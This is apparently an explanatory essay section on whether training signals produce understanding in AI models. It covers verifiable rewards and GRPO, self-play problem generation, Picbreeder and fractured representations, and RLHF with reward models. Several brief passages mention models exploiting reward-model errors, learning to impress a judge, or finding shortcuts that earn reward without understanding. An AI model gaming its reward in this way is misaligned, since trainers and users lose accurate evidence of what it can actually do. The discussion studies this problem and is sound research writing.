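- *Fast to verify:* checking takes a few seconds. A good oral examination might take 20 minutes. One well-chosen question takes much less: is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1, or 30,031, a prime? (It is 59 × 509.) But only an examiner who knew the common mistake would think of asking it.
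- *Scalable to verify:* a checker can handle many solutions at once. A program can mark thousands of answers to a fixed question. An examiner who chooses each question in the light of the last answer can see only one student at a time.
- *Low noise:* the check closely tracks the quality of the solution. A student with a calculator can get 30,031 right without following the proof, and a nervous student who does follow it may get it wrong.
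- *Continuous reward:* it is easy to rank many solutions. An examiner can often tell which of two students understands more, so understanding may even do better here than a sum with one right answer.

The biggest problems with checking understanding are speed and scale. A bank of fixed questions would solve both but add noise, because students can learn the answers. Supporters of automatic checks hope that enough varied questions will keep the noise tolerable.

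Wei's main evidence for his law is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that these are easy to verify. But as he says, a benchmark that was hard to verify would be unlikely to become popular. The record of solved benchmarks would therefore look much the same even if AI were improving just as fast at things that nobody can check.

### Learning from eight attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses automatic checks to train language models. A model attempts a problem, and a verifier such as an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker supplies the reward. In *What is RLVR?*, Kyars says checkable rewards can also come from tools and from the environments in which AI agents work.

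Suppose the problem is to find the remainder on dividing 7¹⁰⁰ by 5. The model makes eight attempts, and two of them reach the right answer, 1. Those two earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, give the formula that a popular method called GRPO uses to turn such rewards into "advantages", which measure how each attempt compares with the rest of the group:

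advantage = (reward − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A passing attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and a failing attempt has −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the words of the two passing attempts more likely and the words of the six failing ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. The model learns by comparing its own attempts, so nobody has to show it a good solution.

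If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The advantages' absolute values have the largest sum when four attempts pass and four fail, so the most useful problems are ones the model solves about half the time.

The verifier in this example checks only the final answer. A model guessing at random among the five possible remainders would also get one or two of its eight attempts right, and each lucky guess would earn the same +1.73 as a sound argument. Over thousands of problems, luck averages out and reliable methods earn more. Trainers can also choose problems whose answers are hard to guess, or ask for proofs in a formal language that a program can check, and some train models to grade proofs written in prose. But a shortcut that reliably produces right answers would still earn as much as a method based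 on understanding.

### Rewards from the world, and games made of language

David Silver, the first author of both board-game papers, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made perhaps the broadest case for this approach in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that learning from human data can take AI only so far, and that agents should learn mainly from the results of their actions, with rewards based on measurements of the world. A fitness assistant's rewards could depend on the user's heart rate and sleep, and a Spanish tutor's on the learner's exam results. The user would choose the goal and give feedback, which would help determine which measurements to reward.

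The Spanish tutor example comes closest to rewarding understanding, but the understanding would be the pupil's, and measuring it depends on people who know Spanish well enough to set a good exam. A tutor that maximised exam results might also drill the pupil on past papers, so even a very accurate real-world measurement can be a proxy for understanding.

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) proposes an approach that relies less on the outside world. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, considers a closed system, which receives no new information from outside. He argues that an agent in such a system can master any capability if it has informative feedback that matches what people want, broad enough experience, and enough capacity and computing power.

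Schaul sets the last condition aside because computing power keeps growing, and concentrates on feedback and breadth of experience. In a closed system, an outside observer may know what good performance is but by definition can't tell the agent, so the agent has to learn from a proxy. The agent can correct its behaviour using this feedback, but has no way to fix errors in the feedback itself. Schaul thinks all current training signals fall short. Prediction loss is tied to real text but is a poor match for how people use models. Human preferences match that use well, but a closed system can't keep consulting people. A reward model can replace people, but the agent may learn to exploit the model's errors.

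Schaul proposes using many narrow games instead of one universal score. Borrowing a term from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he defines a language game as a set of rules, written in code, under which one or more players exchange text and each receive a score at the end. In a negotiation game, two players might value the same items differently and talk until they agree how to divide them. Each player's score would be the value they place on the items they get. Designing a reliable score for each game is feasible, even if nobody can design one for language as a whole.

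Schaul illustrates a closed system with a hypothetical example from mathematics. An agent earns a point for each new proof that a proof checker accepts, and collects intermediate results until it can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, because a program can check the proofs.

### Starting with rewards instead of text

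RLVR usually begins with a model that has already learned to predict text. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) argues that this order limits what rewards can achieve. Most text gives conclusions without the reasoning behind them. A model that reads "5+3=8" and "2+1=3" may learn that an equals sign comes after a plus sign and a number, which lowers its loss without teaching it to add. Later training with rewards starts from these habits. Trainers also usually penalise the model for straying far from them, because otherwise it may learn to produce gibberish that earns a high reward.

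Han and colleagues tested the idea in Go on a small board. One agent learned from rewards alone, while others began by imitating games of the top 100 players. The rewards-only agent won every game against an agent that only imitated. Against agents that imitated first and then learned from rewards, it won 66 percent of games when they had a mild penalty for straying from the imitated play and 92 percent when the penalty was strict. The researchers accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could play equally well.

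They also gave a small language model multiple-choice questions about which vector is at right angles to another. Training with rewards alone raised its score on new questions from 89 to 93 percent. When they trained it on questions and answers before using rewards, it scored 100 percent on the training questions but only 80 percent on new ones. This is decent evidence that copying answers can hinder learning a method. But the model had already learned to predict text, so the experiment did not test whether training should start with rewards.

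Starting with rewards is difficult because a model has to produce a good answer by chance before training can make such answers more likely. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶ possible ten-token answers, and nearly all are nonsense. Han and colleagues suggest beginning with artificial tasks that need only a few symbols and moving on to language later. They concede that this could be very expensive, and that reasoning learned on artificial tasks might not carry over to real ones.

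Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) have since tried a related approach in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, starting with two networks with random weights. The generator writes short computer programs, and the learner tries to predict their output. The researchers rewarded the generator for output that would change the learner's weights in a similar direction to its recent training, which suggests that the output builds on something learnable. They had first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but random bytes are hard to predict and the learner can learn nothing from them.

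As Cowsik and colleagues used more computing power, the learner steadily improved at predicting English text, images and music, although it had never trained on any of them. They did use real text and DNA to choose some of the training settings. The learner improved much more slowly when programs were sampled at random instead of produced by a generator that adapted to it. It presumably picked up general patterns, such as repetition and nesting. These may help it understand many subjects, but self-play would not teach it particular facts, such as the date of a battle.

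### Models that set their own problems

RLVR needs a steady supply of problems at the right difficulty. A model that solves half of a set today may solve nearly all of it next month, so several groups have had models write new problems. *Absolute Zero* (2025) presents a model that sets itself programming puzzles. It must work out what a given program outputs for a given input, find an input that makes a program produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. A computer checks the puzzles and answers by running the code.

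A model can learn from puzzles it wrote itself because some operations are much easier to carry out than to reverse. Multiplying 59 by 509 is easy, but finding the factors of 30,031 takes work. A model can therefore write problems that it can't yet solve reliably but whose answers it already has.

Another method from 2025, R-Zero, does not need a program to check the answers. As Wang and colleagues explain it, a questioner writes a question, a solver answers it several times, and the most common answer becomes the key. The questioner's reward is

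reward = 1 − 2 × |share of answers that match the key − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that are too similar to one another. With eight answers, a question earns 1 if four of them match, 0.5 if six match, and 0 if they all do. This steers the questioner towards questions that the solver gets right about half the time, provided that the most common answer is correct. If the solver states five times out of eight that heavy objects fall faster because they are heavy, this becomes the key, and training makes the mistake more frequent.

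Loops like these tend to stall. Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a model with four billion weights. Its accuracy on mathematics problems peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9. To see why, they trained a small language model on the questions and answers from each round and measured how well it predicted those from the next. By round 3 the new material was no harder to predict than the old, so the loop had stopped producing new content shortly before accuracy peaked. They found the same pattern in five other methods, and propose stopping training when the extra difficulty of predicting new material stays low for two rounds.

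Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, give a more general explanation based on learnable information, meaning patterns that a model of a given size can pick up from data and reuse. Very easy problems contain little of it, and so do problems that are far too hard, because they look like noise to the model. In small experiments with the puzzles from *Absolute Zero*, the amount of learnable information rose and fell between rounds instead of growing. The solver got worse and the puzzles became repetitive. *Absolute Zero* itself had reported that the model tended to write trivial programs that return their input unchanged.

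Board games are less prone to this. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a set of slides on the same work, point out that these loops are not really self-play, because they are not zero-sum games. In chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a player that stops improving starts to lose. A model that sets its own puzzles has no opponent to penalise it for dull ones, and running the code can only check whether its answers are right.

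To keep such a loop going, Liu and colleagues recommend improving the problem-setting and checking roles along with the solver, increasing the model's capacity, and having the system seek outside information. *SPICE* (2025) had already used outside information by having one role, the challenger, write problems based on web documents for another, the reasoner, to solve. This did better than self-play without documents on tests of mathematics and general reasoning. *Dr. Zero* (2026) lets a model search for information as it writes and answers questions. But its performance also peaked early and then fell, according to Liu and colleagues, so access to outside information is not enough by itself. They also say that their method for improving the roles together currently works only in fields where answers are easy to verify.

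### Language has no win condition

Critics object that language as a whole has no equivalent of checkmate, which decides who has won a chess game. Two copies of a model could discuss the causes of the First World War for years, and no rule would settle which of them had understood the subject better.

Schaul replies that language doesn't need a single win condition, since people use it for countless purposes and a program can score the results of many of these. This seems right for negotiating a price or writing a proof, but is less convincing for explaining a war, where the purpose is for somebody to understand it.

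*SCOPE* (2026) tries to extend self-play to such open-ended tasks. A challenger writes a task based on a document, and a machine judge that can see the same document writes a list of criteria for grading the answer. The solver sees only the task, so it has to search for the information it lacks. This gives an essay question something like the final score of a game. However, the solver might well learn to impress the judge, a risk that doesn't arise in chess, where fixed rules decide who wins.

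Even with a good score for every game, someone has to decide which games are worth playing. Schaul assigns this to a "meta-critic", which could let a model play a game for a while and then judge whether the game had helped. Human judgement is slow, but judging whole games would take much less time than judging each attempt. An expert who spent a full day on each of 1,000 games would need less than five working years, against nearly 500 to mark every attempt by DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The expert would still need a way to tell whether a game had improved the model's understanding or only its score, but the number of judgements would be manageable.

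### Checks that are cheap to repeat

A task can be easy to check and still be hard to train on. In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that AI was improving slowly at using web browsers and other ordinary software. Verifier's law would predict fast progress, since it is easy to check whether an online order has gone through. Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, concludes that tasks must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt them repeatedly and in parallel from an identical starting point.

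Programming has this property, because a trainer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a piece of software with a missing feature and see which ones add it. A thousand agents can't practise on Amazon's real checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel accepts that other things also slow progress, such as a shortage of good training data with images. But repeated practice is much harder still for tasks such as building a company, winning a lawsuit or getting a candidate elected. The result may take years, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to find out which speech made the difference.

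One reply from supporters is to build copies of the real thing. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, had already described a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for AI labs, for instance to teach models to use a browser or to write financial models in Excel. Making these copies takes a lot of labour, but Patel expects AI to take over the work as it gets better at programming, and thinks models may then quickly get better at using computers. This reply works well for websites but much less well for electorates, because building a simulation accurate enough to train on would already require a very good understanding of voters.

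The AI labs are also betting that training on enough checkable, repeatable tasks will produce general skills that carry over to other tasks. Whether it will is a question for experiments. Patel is doubtful. In his 2025 essay, he argued that labs would not need to drill models on one skill after another if the models were close to learning as people do.

He is more hopeful about two other possibilities. The more speculative is "dreaming", in which a model builds its own simulation of a situation and practises there. A program called EfficientZero did something similar with Atari video games, which are far simpler than a company or a courtroom. After two hours of play it would probably beat a human novice with the same practice, because it played through dozens of simulated steps for every step in the real game.

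The other possibility is learning on the job. A model might work with someone for a week and receive a thumbs up or down at the end. After a thumbs up, training would adjust the original model to match the predictions it made with the whole week in its memory. This would give feedback on nearly every word without an automatic verifier, but it would depend on the user's judgement of the week, and users may approve of work for reasons other than the understanding behind it.

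Patel's objection applies less to understanding a theorem than to running a company, because a trainer can put the same question about primes to a thousand copies of a model and repeat the test with no memory carried over from the last attempt. The examiner's job is harder, since someone has to judge a thousand different explanations and think of a good follow-up question for each.

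## The view that scores select for performance and leave understanding to chance

Prediction loss, the rules of a game and a verifier all score outputs, regardless of the process that produced them. Sceptics therefore think any understanding that appears during training is there by luck.

Suppose, for example, that two networks have to draw a row of four pixels at positions −2, −1, 1 and 2, with brightnesses of 4, 1, 1 and 4. Network A computes *wx*², with a single weight *w* = 1. Network B computes *ax*² on the left and *bx*² on the right, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. Both draw the row perfectly, so both have a loss of zero. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is also zero, so gradient descent leaves both networks as they are.

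The two networks behave differently when something changes. Raising *w* to 1.5 brightens both halves, whereas raising *a* to 1.5 brightens only the left. If a trainer then shows both networks the right half of a new symmetric row, twice as bright, network A will also get the left half right, because the way it works makes the halves match. Network B will still draw the old left half, since its halves matched only by coincidence.

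*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two internal arrangements can produce all the same observations but different results under an intervention. This matters for understanding because what-if questions are about interventions. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) call ordinary loss functions "underspecified" because they require a network to fit the data but do not constrain how it does so. When data are scarce, many more solutions fit, and many of those are probably disorderly.

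The argument has a limit, which most of the evidence below turns on: a score can separate two arrangements wherever their outputs differ.

### Competence without comprehension

Evolution is the oldest example of selection for performance. In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared a lobster trap with the sieve that a caddis-fly larva uses to collect food from water. The two have strikingly similar features, for similar reasons. The trap's designers knew most of those reasons and could explain them, but nobody knew the reasons for the sieve, including the larva, because natural selection kept the designs that worked. Dennett called such reasons "free-floating rationales". Likewise, a cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, and it doesn't need to know why this helps.

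In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, Dennett described the joint discovery of Darwin and Turing as "competence without comprehension". Computers were once people, many of them women with mathematics degrees, who understood arithmetic, and Turing showed that a machine could do their job without understanding it.

Sceptics can use Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension", but he did not share their view. He thought that comprehension comes in degrees, and that the more competent a machine becomes, the less persuasive it is to insist that it comprehends nothing. In remarks published by Big Think, he said that comprehension is an effect of having many competences, and that people are wrong to treat it as their source. If he was right, training on a score that rewards enough different competences could produce comprehension even though the score doesn't measure it.

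Evolution eventually produced creatures that understand, although its only score was reproduction. Dennett credited language and culture, which let people take over abilities that others had worked out, without repeating the trial and error. Chimpanzees pass on a few traditions, such as cracking nuts, but these don't build on one another as human ones do. Language also supplies tools for thinking, such as long division or the idea of "sour grapes", which make it easier to form hypotheses and notice patterns. On this account, understanding was useful because it made further competences easier to acquire. A trap-maker who knows why a trap works can adapt it to a different catch in an afternoon, whereas the caddis fly's trap changes only through mutation.

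*Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) describes a similar choice between narrow and general solutions. An animal's nervous system might recognise only the exact outline of a rattlesnake, or what snakes have in common. The narrow solution works until the surroundings change, so the general one presumably benefits only animals that meet a variety of snakes.

This history shows that selecting for performance can lead to understanding, but one success after billions of years is weak evidence of how often it will. Language models have an advantage over the caddis fly, since their training text is full of the thinking tools that Dennett described. But he also pointed out that people can use language to pass on a recipe or formula they don't understand, and a model could do the same.

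### Two skulls

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found pairs of real networks similar to networks A and B. One of each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor picked one or more interesting images from a set of 15, and the site produced 15 new ones by randomly altering the networks behind those picked. Visitors could publish their results for others to continue from. Stanley, one of the site's creators, reports in his slides *The Picbreeder Experiment* that over 1,000 people produced almost 10,000 images in the first seven years.

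Each image comes from its own small network, which takes a pixel's coordinates *x* and *y* and its distance from the centre, *d* = √(*x*² + *y*²), and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws the picture, so the picture shows everything the network does. Researchers can also draw a picture for each neuron by colouring every pixel according to how strongly the neuron responds there. Some neurons apply a bell curve, which has the same value at *x* and −*x*. Anything the network computes from that value and *y* has matching left and right halves, as in network A.

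The best-known Picbreeder image is a skull, which users reached in 74 generations (Woolley and Stanley, 2011, *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*). Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish, and users chose them because they liked them, without trying to breed a skull. A car took 106 generations (Woolley and Stanley, 2014, *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*). One person usually tires after 10 to 20 generations, so chains of users shared the work.

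If each choice picked one image out of 15, it supplied at most 3.9 bits, and all 74 supplied fewer than 300. That is very little guidance, but the figure makes the method look more efficient than it was. It omits every unsuccessful line of descent, and the skull is famous because it stood out among thousands of published images.

For the second skull, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the Picbreeder network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation, because gradient descent got stuck on the original wiring. They then gave it random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull, using all 256 × 256 pixels at each step. The new skull looked identical to the old one.

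The networks that produced them look very different. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network's patterns are irregular and finely detailed, and left-right symmetry appears only in the final output.

Kumar and colleagues then varied single weights and redrew the image each time, the same test as changing *w* or *a* in the small example. One weight in the Picbreeder network changed the height of the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the skull in meaningless ways. The results were similar for a butterfly and an apple. A single weight swung the Picbreeder apple's stem from side to side, but weights that resized the trained apple also changed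 its stem.

Kumar and colleagues call this disorder a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is the way a network encodes what it has learned. It is fractured if the network handles one idea in several disconnected places, as the trained network did with the two halves of the skull. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, like the apple's size and stem. They hypothesize that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, possibly in large models too. They compare the result to spaghetti code, in which a programmer pastes slightly different versions of the same routine into many files.

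Kumar and colleagues tested the objection that the trained network might be orderly in a way that single neurons don't reveal, because each neuron could carry a mixture of several tidy patterns. They separated each layer's activity into its main patterns of variation and found only slightly more order. They also varied groups of weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on how the patterns are divided among neurons. The Picbreeder skull still changed sensibly, while the trained one still fell apart. Networks built from a more standard type of neuron were disorderly too. These results are good evidence that the difference is real, though the researchers judged it by eye, on only three images.

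### What made the Picbreeder networks orderly

Picbreeder's users saw only pictures, so they could not have selected directly for orderly networks, and they were not trying to select for an understanding of skulls. The experiment does not compare an automatic score with human judgement of understanding, since both methods worked from outputs alone. In one respect it counts against the sceptics, because choosing among outputs produced orderly networks without anyone looking inside. Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017), in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, had already studied many Picbreeder networks and often found this kind of order.

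Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery matters. Symmetry entered the skull's ancestry between generations 20 and 36, before anything looked like a skull, and later generations inherited it. Orderly networks may also have had more appealing offspring, since a random change to one usually gives another coherent picture. So the difference in structure did affect what people saw, but in the next 15 images rather than the current one. Gradient descent on a fixed picture has no similar test, because the target never changes.

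A fixed target seems to cause trouble even without gradient descent. Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's evolutionary program with six of its images as targets, replacing the human choices with an automatic score. The program produced much larger networks than necessary for the simpler images and never reached the more complex ones.

How a network is connected also affects the patterns that form inside it. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse connections of a Picbreeder network, randomised the other weights and retrained it with gradient descent. With suitable settings, this produced some symmetric internal patterns. They also repeatedly removed near-duplicate neurons from a densely connected network, retraining it after each round. This cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric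 patterns.

To measure the effect, Do and colleagues slightly changed each weight and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. Three standard methods of shrinking a network to the same size scored zero, while theirs always scored above zero. Each image also had its own best number of layers, and the score fell quickly with more or fewer. Gradient descent can therefore find partly orderly solutions, but a trainer who doesn't know the right number of layers and connections may need luck.

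Nobody yet knows whether machines could make the choices that people made. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models as its users (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). The models tended to publish quickly and stop, so the researchers made every session last 20 generations. People produced more varied and evocative images and took bigger leaps. For example, one human line of descent reached a car by way of a face, an eye and a frog, whereas a machine line went through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Earle and colleagues aimed to recreate the original site's conditions, not to match the quality of its networks.

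### From skulls to language models

Kumar and colleagues treat the skull network as a small-scale example of everything a large model can do. The comparison is weakest on data, because the skull network learned a single image and saw every pixel of it, so it gained little by storing the matching halves only once. A language model has to handle far more text than it can memorise, and the earlier argument about compression suggests that it saves space by reusing one procedure in many places.

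*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows how many fewer dimensions a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can use when it represents independent things separately. Tracking ten independent things that can each be in one of two states takes 1,024 dimensions if the model represents every combination, but only ten if it represents each thing separately. This difference strongly favours keeping independent things apart, though real subjects rarely divide so neatly.

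Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might help. A network trained on trillions of skulls might learn to represent symmetry once and use it everywhere, but they have not tested this. They worry most about the frontiers of knowledge, where data will always be scarce.

Their examples from language models are suggestive but old. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials out of three, then failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but we can't tell from its correct answers whether it had learned one general way of counting or just how to cover more cases. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's.

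Sheppard and colleagues report mixed evidence on newer models. GPT-5 did 18.3 percent worse at following instructions when the wording changed and the meaning stayed the same. But researchers have also found that language models encode colours, days of the week and counting in simple, regular shapes. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may have orderly representations of well-covered topics and fractured ones of topics with little data. They also mention Nick Cammarata's recent suggestion that networks are easier to understand than researchers had thought. Even if he is right, a network that is easy to understand could store the same idea in several places.

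By the behavioural definition of understanding, a model that answered every what-if question correctly would understand its subject, however untidy it was inside. The skull networks take only pixel positions as input, so people can pose what-if questions to them only by changing their weights. People can ask a language model such questions directly, and some kinds of fracture will then show up as wrong answers. The hypothesis is more troubling for a model's future learning, because its present answers may be a poor guide to how easily it can build on them.

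### Adding the inside to the score

Kumar and colleagues proposed no remedy, but Sheppard and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, have since tried one. Alongside the main network, they train a small second network to compress the main network's internal activity into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Regular patterns are easier to compress. The main network's loss becomes

loss = task loss + *λ* × reconstruction error

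where *λ* sets how much regularity counts. The second network learns only from the activity it already reconstructs best. If it learned from everything, it could adapt to the disorder, and the main network would have less need to become tidy.

On the Picbreeder butterfly, this produced networks with noticeably more symmetric internal patterns, although the results varied with the random starting weights. The researchers then tested whether more regular networks also learn better, using division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with remainders. Here 1 ÷ 2 = 49, because 49 × 2 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. They trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the rest. Such networks often solve the training problems early but fail on new ones for a long time before suddenly succeeding, which researchers call grokking.

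| Training method | Median steps to 99 percent on new problems | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Ordinary loss and regularity score | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |
| Ordinary loss and penalty on large weights | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| All three | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |

The rows with a regularity score show the fastest version, which applied the score to the network's attention, the part that controls how information moves between positions in the text. The steps also take more computing than usual, because a second network must be trained. Some versions worked even when the second network kept its random starting weights, so part of the benefit may come from limiting how varied the main network's activity can be.

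The first row counts against the strict sceptical view. With enough training, an ordinary loss led to a method that worked on new problems in all eight runs. The subject was tiny and closed, and half of all possible problems were available for training, but it still seems wrong to attribute such a consistent result to chance.

The regularity score shows that a training signal can depend on more than a model's outputs. It is still a proxy, though, and optimising for it involves a trade-off. The more orderly butterfly networks drew the insect's small body slightly less accurately, apparently in exchange for a more regular internal structure. Sheppard and colleagues have not yet tried the method on large language models, and the current version requires short, fixed-length inputs in which each position always has the same role.

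## The view that people must judge and machines can extend their judgement

A physics teacher can usually tell which of two explanations of a falling feather is better, but would struggle to write a rule that picks the better one every time. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued that reward functions are hard to design partly because users have only an implicit understanding of what they want. They proposed learning the reward function from the user instead, then using it to train a system.

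On this view, people need to mark only some of the attempts themselves. If a machine can learn to predict their verdicts from a few thousand examples, it can mark the remaining millions of attempts.

### From comparisons to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To train a language model to explain physics, it would work like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, such as why a feather falls more slowly than a stone.
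2. A person reads both and picks the better one.
3. After collecting many such choices, the trainer fits a reward model to them. This is usually a copy of the language model, altered to produce a single number instead of text.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to read these answers.

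Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Most trainers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then

probability that a person prefers A = exp(*a*) ÷ (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

where exp(*a*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *a*. With scores of 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 percent. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73 percent, since only the gap matters. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Elo ratings in chess work in the same way, and a gap of 1 here corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

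The reward model learns from the same kind of penalty as a language model, but it predicts the person's choice instead of the next word. If it gives A a 73 percent chance, the penalty is 0.45 bits when the person picks A and 1.89 bits when the person picks B.

The formula simplifies how people judge. It gives each answer one number, so it cannot represent a reader who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also assumes that people almost never make mistakes when two answers' numbers are far apart.

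### Backflips, summaries and instructions

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one. The system never saw the real score. On eight robot tasks, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with about 700 comparisons per task. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. For example, the system never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers allowed for careless mistakes by assuming people choose at random 10 percent of the time.

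They also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, using about 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) calls a backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but a robot trained with it flipped much less elegantly.

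Judging was cheap in these experiments. A comparison took a non-expert three to five seconds, and the researchers estimated that 5,000 of them would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Explanations take far longer to judge. If an expert spent ten minutes on each comparison, 900 of them would take 150 hours.

A clip of a backflip also shows judges everything they need to see, but a good explanation may not show that a pupil understands, because the pupil may have memorised it. To address this, a trainer could ask experts to compare whole conversations, including follow-up questions, though each comparison would take longer. Christiano and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which longer clips improved the reward model more per comparison but less per frame.

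Researchers have since refined both which comparisons people make and what feedback they give. Christiano and colleagues mostly asked people to compare clips on which several reward models disagreed, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) got better results from a small number of comparisons by pairing answers with similar records so far, as Swiss chess tournaments pair players.

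*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) uses clips from a simulator the system has learned. After 20 minutes of human feedback, methods based on comparisons did much better than one based on simpler labels, but comparisons alone had no obvious effect on safety. The only method that stood out on safety, after 40 minutes of feedback, also asked people to justify their choices.

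In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the method to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. They objected to prediction loss because it doesn't distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, which took thousands of hours of labelling.

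A model with 1.3 billion weights, trained with human feedback, wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Some of the improvement came from longer summaries, but after the researchers corrected for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-weight model trained with feedback about 65 percent of the time. That model also summarised news articles well without any training on news.

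The reward model had learned to score more than fluency. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97 percent of the time, so it was tracking who did what, even though nobody had written a rule for this. But it was also biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the better version higher 63 percent of the time, while people chose it 76 percent of the time.

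*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to another 33,000. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, which is efficient because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons between pairs. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts without human labels. People preferred the answers of the smallest resulting model, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

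The researchers also trained GPT-3 on two large collections of existing language tasks, most of which a program could score. People preferred InstructGPT, which was trained with human feedback, to the resulting models in 78 and 79 percent of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues point out that classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically, made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57 percent. This is decent evidence that people's judgement adds something automatic scores miss. But the test favoured InstructGPT, because it was trained on the preferences of much the same people who judged the comparisons.

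None of these studies asked people to judge understanding directly, and improvements in helpfulness are only indirect evidence of it. When working from a supplied text, InstructGPT invented facts in 21 percent of answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But it sometimes followed an instruction based on a false premise, which someone who understood the subject would have questioned.

RLHF remains a central part of training language models, according to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), but trainers have changed and added to the 2022 recipe. Some train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. For mathematics and programming, verifiers now supply much of the reward.

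Other researchers look for human judgement they don't have to pay for. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on ordinary chatbot conversations, using an AI model to infer from each user's next message how satisfied the user was with the previous answer. In a sample of these messages, 82 percent expressed no opinion of the answer, 17 percent were negative and only 1 percent were positive. They still extracted 186,000 usable examples.

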